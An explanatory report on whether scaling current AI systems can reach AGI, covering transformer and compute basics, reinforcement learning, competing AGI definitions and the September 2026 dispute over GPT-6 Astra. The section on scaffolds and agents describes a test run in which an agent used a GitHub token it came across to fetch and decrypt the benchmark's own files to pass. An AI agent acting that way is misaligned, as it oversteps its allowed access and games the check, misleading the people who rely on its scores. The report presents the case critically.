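# Can scaling current AI reach AGI, and is anything stopping developers from trying?

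## The two claims and how today's AI systems are built

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ, some by a lot. Several of the largest AI companies say openly that they are trying to build it. Their main method is to give more computing power to the kind of system they already have. Two claims about this effort often appear together. The scaling claim is that giving existing kinds of AI system more computing power is enough to reach AGI. The no-brake claim is that nothing is stopping developers from trying.

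People in the field disagree about the first claim. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that computing power drives progress in machine intelligence and that new algorithms are mostly discoveries made along the way. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots). The disagreement is partly over words, since "scaling" can mean only making models bigger, or it can include everything developers have added to them since. For the second claim, a brake is anything that makes a developer train or release less, later or differently than it otherwise would, even if the developer doesn't stop.

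Either claim can be true or false whatever the truth of the other, which leaves four possibilities:

| | No brake holds | A brake holds |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | Developers reach AGI by the present route, as fast as they can go | The present route leads to AGI, but developers go slower or stop short |
| Scaling is not enough | Developers go as fast as they can and still fall short, unless someone finds what is missing | Developers hold back on a route that would not have reached AGI anyway |

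The two claims are logically independent. Proving that a chip shortage will prevent the largest training runs would not show what those runs would have produced. In practice, though, beliefs about one claim can affect the other. Pachocki expects the capability jumps to continue, and partly for that reason hopes for voluntary slowdowns.

### Networks, parameters and transformers

A neural network is a very long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next units. The weights are the network's parameters. Programmers choose the layout of the units, but an automatic procedure adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs improve, which is why Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed".

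A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

The companies with the strongest models keep most details of their training private, so an open model makes a better example. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of six language models built by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team released the weights, code, training logs and 380 checkpoints from training. The largest model, the flagship, is not the best in the world, but much of the field shares its design and training methods.

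That design is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (6,144 of them in the flagship) and passes the lists through a stack of layers (61 here). Each layer does two jobs. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols:

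softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax makes the weights add up to one. In a computer program, this lets the model use a variable's definition on line 3 when it processes the variable's name on line 90.

The layer's second job is to process each token separately, using a feed-forward network. To save computation, most of the flagship's layers hold 192 alternative feed-forward blocks, or "experts", and a small router picks eight of them for each token, alongside one that always runs. The model therefore uses only about 23.6 billion of its 379 billion parameters on any one token.

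### Pretraining

The flagship model began with random weights, so its first guesses were about as accurate as picking at random from its vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

Pretraining, the long first phase of training, changes this. The training program shows the model a passage and compares its prediction at every position with the actual next token. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is near zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. The K2 Team repeated this step 450,000 times, on about 34 million tokens at a time, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and other material. Much of this data is synthetic,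 meaning that software, including other AI models, generated it.

During the run, the loss sometimes rose sharply for no obvious reason, and the team resumed training from an earlier checkpoint 40 times. The loss averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps. If this is in the usual natural-log units, the model gave the right token a typical probability of about 38%.

Training pushes the flagship's weights towards capturing grammar, chemistry and Python because these help it predict text; nobody programmed them in. A shorter phase, called mid-training, continued in the same way on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, including records of AI agents at work. It also lengthened the context, the text the model can take into account at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 500,000.

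### Compute as a quantity

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D).

C ≈ 6ND

The six comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. Going back through the network to work out the corrections takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each training token therefore takes about 6N operations.

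Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations.

A machine doing a million billion operations per second would take nearly 19 years to do that much computation. A thousand such machines, working perfectly together, would take about a week. Developers choose how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and training tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used about the same amount of compute, but with four times as many parameters and far fewer tokens.

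Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with a fuller count of the computation for six models, and the fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. The rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another in attention. Kaplan and colleagues treated this as small when the model's lists of numbers are longer than about a twelfth of the context. The flagship easily meets this condition in pretraining, but not in its last mid-training stages, where the context is very long and the rule underestimates the computation.

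For a model with experts, N should count only the parameters used on each token, because the others add no computation. The flagship's pretraining therefore takes 6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (15.1 × 10¹²), or about 2.1 × 10²⁴, operations. That is between three and four times Chinchilla's total, although the flagship uses a third as many parameters per token.

### Reinforcement learning

A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but not necessarily at completing tasks. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a checking program or another AI model scores the result, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

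The K2 Team had the model attempt each task several times and compared the attempts with one another. An attempt with score r gets the value

A = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose the model tries a task four times and succeeds once, scoring 1, 0, 0 and 0. The success gets an adjusted score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the others. If every attempt gets the same score, there is nothing to compare, and the team discards the group. Because training depends on these scores, RL works best where somebody can check the answer.

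The team trained five copies of the flagship this way, one each for web search, office work, using software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included admitting ignorance). The office-work copy's average score on its training tasks rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. The team then combined the five copies' weights into a single model, which took minutes. Finally, they fine-tuned that model on worked demonstrations, most of them generated by two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used the same methods in a different order, fine-tuning a specialist for each subject, applying RL to each one, and then training a single model to imitate them all.

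Transformer credits reinforcement learning on checkable tasks with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, while most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights.

### Inference compute, scaffolds and agents

Running a finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, it comes to about 2N operations per token, or 47 billion for the flagship. Users can get better answers by using more of it, for example by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or make several attempts and keep the best. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model resolved 63.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The same trained model resolved 71.2% when given extra, guided computation during the test.

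A language model by itself can only produce tokens. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory, instructions or other copies of itself to work with. The scaffold reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it, and adds the results to the text that the model sees next. A model running in such a loop towards a goal is an agent. The scaffold also sets limits on the agent; for example, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tested coding agents in a scaffold called OpenHands, with a limit of 200 or 250 turns per attempt.

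The K2 Team tested its flagship model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent must finish by typing commands into a computer. The scaffold, Terminus-2, gives the model a live terminal and rejects any reply not in the right format. The agent passed 37.8% of its attempts after mid-training and 46.1% after RL, although the RL had included no tasks of this sort. The released version passed 70.2%.

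The last and largest jump in the score came with fine-tuning, partly because it gave the model practice with this particular scaffold, Terminus-2. The demonstrations included Terminus-2 sessions, from which the model learned the reply format. It also learned to wait when the terminal stalls, whereas earlier versions had often kept sending interrupt commands. The score therefore depends on both the model and how well it fits the scaffold.

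*K2-Horizon* quotes at length from one of the passing attempts, which shows how an agent works. The task was to recover a damaged database of 11 records. The agent opened the database and found only five. By turn 12 it had worked out that opening the file had deleted the log that held the rest. By turn 20 it had concluded that recovery on that machine was impossible, but it had also noticed an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched there, found the test's own public files, downloaded a copy of the missing log, decrypted it and restored all 11 records.

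The automatic check passed this attempt. The team also used an AI judge to review the passes, and it counted this attempt and 23 others out of 500 as cheating. Scoring those 24 as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In December 2026 three American companies lead: Anthropic, whose strongest public model is Claude Fable 5.2; OpenAI, with GPT-6.2 Astra; and Google, with Gemini 4 Neon. Their order depends on the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put the two models in its title at the top of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 professional tasks but found it poor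 at software engineering. Competition on both ability and price drives development. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic had undercut OpenAI by 20%.

Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are some way behind, and they publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In one test reported by the K2 Team, models were asked to find known flaws in 200 mathematics papers. The best model with public weights found 51.5% of the flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%.

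The leading companies openly say they are working toward AGI. OpenAI's *Technology Explained* (2023) states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and Pachocki lists "a personal AGI" for everyone among its three main goals. Transformer reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

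## What counts as AGI

Whether scaling can reach AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and people who agree about what today's models can do still disagree about the definition. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI met some of the older definitions years ago but still lacks essential faculties under others.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what a system gets done and how much help it needs, not how it thinks. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wage bill, and the Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a strict reader could insist on robots that lay bricks. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a vaguer definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

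Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from psychology instead. They count a system as AGI if it is at least as good as a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To make this measurable they borrow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, give each a tenth of the marks, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. A system with full marks is an AGI. These are the scores, out of 10 for each ability, for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

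| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new things | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving what is known | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

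The zeros for storage mean that neither model could, for example, recall the plot of a film from last weekend or keep to a format a colleague explained on Tuesday. Both models lost marks on retrieval because they often made things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead. A system with 90% overall but 0% for storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average and proposes a score that depends on how balanced the abilities are. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would give both models zero. The top of the scale is also odd, because full marks require mastery of everything tested, which is more than a university degree guarantees.

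François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that measuring skill is a mistake to begin with. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at a task and still be hopeless at anything else. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes account of what the system had built in (its priors), how much practice it got (its experience), and how far the tasks differ from that practice (generalisation difficulty). Leaving out the weights and averages of the full formula, a system that reaches a given level of skill on a task scores roughly

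generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million. By Chollet's measure, the first is far more intelligent. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on his idea, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, with no more effort than a person needs.

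Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This definition requires much more ability than the others, but it doesn't specify how much data the system needed to get there.

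### How the systems of late 2026 measure up

Under the economic definition, there is good evidence of performance but weaker evidence of autonomy. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Kan and colleagues' ranking, but this is weaker evidence because the ranking only compares models with one another. When Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees on any task.

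Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes a more ordinary test, in which Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours, which does not seem "highly autonomous".

Halperin would use real interest rates as a sign of AGI, since they should rise by about one percentage point for each point of extra economic growth. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres. However, the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US Treasury yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases, which suggests investors were disappointed. These movements are evidence about what investors expect, though, and an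 AI could outperform people at most work well before companies had reorganised to use it.

There is no up-to-date score for the cognitive profile. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so any total for Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is a guess. Some gaps have probably narrowed. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, but Astra is very good at something similar in ARC Prize's games.

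Memory storage is harder to judge. Developers still freeze a model's weights after training, and the usual substitute for storing new memories is a very long context or a file of notes that the scaffold feeds back in. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. If such substitutes don't count as memory storage, no current system can score above 90%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related gap in the definition, which does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

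Chollet's definition of AGI is the one Astra comes closest to meeting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and in one set-up Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the world mostly doesn't. The result also calls for caution because the action count starts when the game does and excludes the enormous amount of text the model learned from beforehand. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term AGI early on, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. If pretraining counts as experience, Astra is a very inefficient learner. ARC Prize tries to address this by designing games that require only basic knowledge that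 everyone has, so that reading more should help less.

Developers can already run thousands of copies of a model at once, so Amodei's country of geniuses exists in one sense. Whether the copies are geniuses depends on the field. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September that an unreleased OpenAI model, stronger than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, an achievement worthy of a Nobel laureate. But Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Amodei's standard is genius in most fields, and so far there is evidence of it in only a few.

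The tests give different results mainly because they treat learning differently. A model that forgets everything between sessions fails Hendrycks's test, whatever else it can do. The same model might pass OpenAI's if written notes can replace memory well enough for most jobs, or Amodei's if it can prove theorems and design drugs without remembering earlier sessions.

### The dispute of September 2026

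OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to attach consequences to reaching AGI, and the two companies reportedly considered defining it as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit.

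It isn't clear which definition Brockman had in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that it was "generally smarter than humans", and wrongly attributed those words to the Charter. Axios cited the economic definition. According to Information Age, the evidence Brockman promoted was Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning rather than paid work. In the same article, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, objected that the test covers only one part of AGI and doubted that a single test will ever cover all of it.

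Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," but didn't define it. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but nobody has shown that Astra can do this. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that it remains "a hypothetical" until someone builds such a business with a model. TechSpot (2026) reported that on an earnings call in August Huang called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. It is strange to call an intelligence general if it is general only for certain tasks. Huang also has a stake in the answer, which doesn't make the claim false but is a good reason to ask for a definition. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

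The best-known rejection came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI does not prove AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that general intelligence has always meant flexibility in the real world, not high benchmark scores. As a concrete test, Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a late-2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had managed any of the ten.

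Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* but several of the ten tasks in his bet look more like superintelligence (ability far beyond any person's). The accusation is partly fair, since very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-winning screenplay. But Marcus agreed to the bet almost a year before the paper appeared, so the tasks were not a retreat from its definition. Using the paper's definition would not change the result either, because Astra would still have to show that it can store new memories.

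The two sides could disagree about whether AGI had arrived without disputing what Astra can do. Brockman made a personal judgement about a word he considered fuzzy, Huang gave no standard, and Marcus gave standards that Astra had not met. The claim that AGI had arrived was not supported in a way that anyone could check.

### Two objections to the yardstick

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the term "AGI" has misled people. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel, he argued that the term caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI". Chess programs could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else, so people wanted an AI that could do everything. Pretraining then seemed to provide it, because more pretraining made a model better at nearly everything at once. Together, the term and pretraining encouraged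 people to picture AGI as a finished mind that already knows how to do every job. By that standard, Sutskever said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning, or improving through experience. He compared a very advanced AI to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor but is neither yet.

The history is broadly right. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits Goertzel with popularising the term in 2007, in explicit contrast to narrow AI. But Goertzel wrote of solving general problems "in the same sense that a human can", so people did count as general in the original sense. The objection is therefore strongest against OpenAI's and Amodei's definitions, since no single person outperforms others at most jobs or rivals Nobel laureates in most fields. It is much weaker against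 Hendrycks's definition, which tests whether a system can store new memories, and has almost no force against Chollet's, which is about learning itself.

Pachocki objects on more practical grounds. He argues that the intelligence that comes from scaling is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI need not match every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous. It "just needs to surpass enough of them". Astra is an example. OpenAI rated it "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An AI with poor long-term memory can still do a lot of harm by hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues account for such cases by defining several other milestones, including an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out all of AI research by itself. Some of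 these could come before AGI, so the case for slowing down does not depend on agreeing what AGI is.

### Looser definitions favour scaling

The looser the definition of AGI, the easier it is to defend the claim that scaling can reach it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. If they were right, scaling has already succeeded. On Google DeepMind's scale, the answer depends on which level counts as AGI. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, explains that "competent" AI beats the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, while "expert" AI beats 90% of skilled adults. Even in its 2025 update, the DeepMind paper rated AI as "emerging", one level below competent.

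The claim that scaling can reach AGI is plausible under OpenAI's definition, because newer models keep getting better at office work and the main doubt is whether they will become reliable enough to work unsupervised. The claim is harder to support under Hendrycks's definition. Seven of the ten scores rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but memory storage stayed at zero, so the trend gives no reason to expect further scaling to fix it. Under Chollet's definition, scaling can even lower a system's measured intelligence, because extra training data raises its skill but also increases its experience, which the formula divides by.

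Anyone who argues that scaling will reach AGI has to use the same definition of AGI throughout. Rising scores on office tasks, for example, are good evidence that scaling will produce an AI that outperforms people at most paid work, but much weaker evidence that the same AI could learn a new trade as quickly as an apprentice.

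## What counts as scaling and what counts as a new architecture

In 2020, "scaling" meant training a bigger network on more text. Many people now use the word for everything that developers have added since, so the scaling claim comes in at least three versions:

| Claim | What AGI needs |
|---|---|
| Strict | Larger transformers, more data and more pretraining compute |
| Middle | The same, plus more reinforcement learning and inference compute |
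| Broad | All of that, plus scaffolds and the modest changes of design that developers find along the way |

Here, a "new architecture" means a change in how a system represents or learns things, if using more compute with existing methods would not produce that change. Engineers use "architecture" more narrowly, to mean the layout of a network.

People who seem to disagree about scaling often mean different things by it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently bet that there is another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". (LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, were a leading design for language before 2017 that read text one token at a time and carried a running summary forward.) Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took the remark as a sign that insiders are losing faith in "pure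 scaling". But Altman predicted a large gain, which is different from saying that AGI depends on it. Pachocki doesn't defend pure scaling in this strict sense either, since his account of progress includes new algorithms and a new kind of training.

LeCun and Pachocki do disagree about the broad claim. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the history of AI as a family tree and looks for the latest ancestor that AGI will share with today's chatbots. LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but not from language models, while Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Hassabis is undecided, giving even odds that one or two big ideas are missing.

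### Cheaper layers

*Prompt Geometry* (2026) treats GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, as having the same architecture as current frontier models and differing only in width, depth and training data. This is broadly right, because both alternate attention with feed-forward blocks, but it omits two changes that have made transformers much cheaper to run.

One is the mixture-of-experts layer, the arrangement of router and experts that the K2 Team's flagship uses. The idea is as old as the transformer. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports, researchers compared such layers with ordinary ones in 2017, and Switch Transformers simplified routing in 2022 by sending each input to only one expert. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

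The other is more efficient attention. In the original form, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's new layers merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers then pick out the most relevant entries, while others merge many more tokens at a time and use all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of context, *DeepSeek-V4* needs 27% of the compute per token that the company's previous model needed, and a tenth of the memory for stored keys and values.

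Both changes amount to a discount. A developer with enough chips could have got roughly the same result from the old layers by paying more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measure such discounts for training. Suppose the old method reaches some level of performance with C operations and the new one reaches it with only

C / f(C).

The gain is then f(C). The value for mixture-of-experts, about 2, comes from earlier research. In tests that removed several smaller refinements from a small transformer, most were worth less than a factor of two, and their value changed little as compute grew.

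The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was about 350 times at 2023 compute levels.

This suggests a rough test. If a change reduces the compute needed by a fixed factor, using more compute would have had the same effect, so the change is part of scaling. If its advantage over the old design keeps growing as compute increases, it makes sense to call it a new architecture. More efficient attention is a borderline case. It saves more compute as the text gets longer, but the network still learns and represents text in much the same way, so "modest change of design" seems fair. The test rests on a long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million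 parameters. It also measures only how well a network predicts text, so it is not much use for judging reasoning models.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first in a line of models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. It used the same kind of network as earlier models but was trained differently. Pachocki says the first convincing results came in mid-2023, from a project called RLSlow, and describes the method as "unlocking" the ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

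Reasoning models such as o1 combined the old idea with a new one. Pretraining had already supplied part of the ability, as "unlocking" suggests, because the training data is full of people's written reasoning. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a right answer by its own route, and extra pretraining would not have added that. Astral Codex Ten lists chain of thought and test-time compute among six landmark discoveries, alongside the transformer. The new idea also did not come from simply adding compute. Sutskever told Patel that o1's reasoning arguably did not use especially much of it.

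Reasoning models therefore use an old architecture with a new training method. They fall outside the strict claim, and the middle claim exists largely because of them. Developers then scaled up the new method aggressively. In November 2025 Sutskever repeated to Patel a claim circulating online that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Each long attempt in reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and the model learns relatively little from it.

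### Calculators, code and proof checkers

A language model that needs 17-digit arithmetic can guess the digits one token at a time or write a line of Python to compute them. Marcus considers the second option a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a 3,167-line component near its centre, with 486 branch points and IF-THEN rules nested 12 deep, and concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

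The first half of this is reasonable, because a Python interpreter follows exact rules and a system that relies on one is more than a neural network. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count code interpreters as a neurosymbolic approach, but concede in a footnote that it's debatable whether they qualify in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Scientific American calls the definition of the field "blurry".

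The second half needs a comparison that Marcus doesn't offer, between a weaker and a stronger model using the same scaffold. The K2 Team's results on terminal tasks come close to this, because the pass rate nearly doubled as the model got more training while the scaffold stayed the same. The hand-written rules were useful, but they didn't change, so they can't explain the increase.

Tools fit the broad claim but not the strict or middle ones. No amount of training turns a network into a Python interpreter, but a scaffold can supply one without changing the network. If somebody builds AGI from a transformer with a Python session attached, Pachocki could count it as a success for scaling, and Marcus could count the same system as a success for neurosymbolic AI.

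### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents working in parallel found the proof in 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI executives told reporters that the work had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

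That is a lot of text but not a lot of compute by the standards of training. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so writing 130 billion tokens costs about as much as training on 43 billion. If OpenAI pretrained its model on as many tokens as the K2 Team used for its flagship, 15.1 trillion, the writing took about 0.3% of the pretraining compute. (This leaves out everything the agents read, which could be several times more.)

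The run is a good example of scaling by numbers, in which a developer adds more copies of a model instead of making the model bigger. But it is much weaker evidence of what adding copies can do alone, because so much else changed too. The agents used an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than Astra, and staff swapped in a further trained version partway through. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. People gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to spread the best insights between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

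The staff also gave the agents a solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours, so a hard open problem did not always need thousands of agents. OpenAI gives no result for 100 agents on Navier–Stokes, or for 10,000 copies of an older model, so nobody can tell how much of the credit belongs to the number of agents and how much to their quality. The whole system easily fits the broad claim, because it is inference compute organised by a scaffold.

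### Weights that change in use

The systems described so far all work with frozen weights. Sutskever's eager 15-year-old would instead keep learning on the job. Patel added in the same interview that copies in different jobs could pool what they learned, which people can't do.

Whether this counts as scaling depends on how a developer does it. If a company collects records of its model's work and runs the usual reinforcement learning on them every night, that is scaling, because the model keeps improving but only the frequency of training has grown. A network that adjusted its own weights after a single correction, kept the lesson for good and lost nothing it knew before would be a new architecture in the sense used here, even if every layer were still a transformer layer, because more of today's training would not produce it. *DeepSeek-V4* lists online learning, in which a model learns from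 data as it arrives, among "future paradigms" still to explore.

### Recipes and discoveries

Sutskever thinks the boundary is permanently blurred. He told Patel that pretraining was one particular recipe, which companies loved as a low-risk investment because more data and compute reliably gave a better model. Developers then moved on to reinforcement learning, and they may move again, perhaps to value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before the final score is available. If someone finds an entirely different way to train models, he asked, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" He thinks the field has returned to an age of research, now with bigger computers.

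This is a fair description of what developers do, but it makes the broad claim hard to test, because a defender can always call an idea modest once it has worked.

Pachocki credits new algorithms largely to scaling, arguing that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. For example, OpenAI scaled up recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, to model language, and that work was a precursor of its GPT models.

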